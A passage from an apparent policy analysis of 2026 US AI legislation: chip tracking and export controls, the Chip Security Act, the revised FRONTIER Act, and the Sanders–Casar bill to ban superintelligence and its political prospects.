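These measures leave American companies free to build superintelligence. The measures could still help with a halt, because a longer lead would let the United States slow down at less risk, and tracking chips would make a treaty easier to verify. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but in December Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to install software that can locate its chips.

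The tracking may be weak at first. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March made on-site inspections only one of several options. The bill also described the inspections as "periodic", which could give a smuggler time to move chips before an inspector arrived.

The controls could also make a treaty harder to reach. China objected to them in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The former congressman in Townhall compares them to a 1998 law that restricted exports of American satellites and led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. If China develops a complete supply chain of its own, other countries will no longer be able to pressure it by withholding chips. But China has wanted such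 a supply chain for years, so looser controls might not stop it from building one.

#### Proposals for the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Kasanmascheff reports that the revised version would set a federal minimum for safeguards and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective, much as Amodei's principles would.

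Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Employees of several leading AI companies endorsed it, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department had staff and safety rules, nobody could train or modify a system above a compute threshold. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times MIRI's ceiling but below outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute. The department would adjust the threshold every year, which could account for efficiency gains. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

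Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By most definitions that is AGI, so the permanent ban would cover much more than its name suggests. It might even cover some existing models, depending on how a court read "broad range".

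The bill would apply only in the United States, although it would make a worldwide ban the aim of American foreign policy. Unless other countries agreed quickly, the United States would be pausing alone, and MIRI expects a pause by one country to gain only about six months.

Voters' hostility to data centres is a poor guide to the bill's chances. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that communities voted on roughly 45 local measures about data centres at the midterms and passed about 33 that restrict them. Voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A restriction on one site can also just move the computing elsewhere.

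TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. Even if both chambers passed it, Trump, who opposes anything that would stifle AI, could veto it. Overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and therefore many Republican votes.
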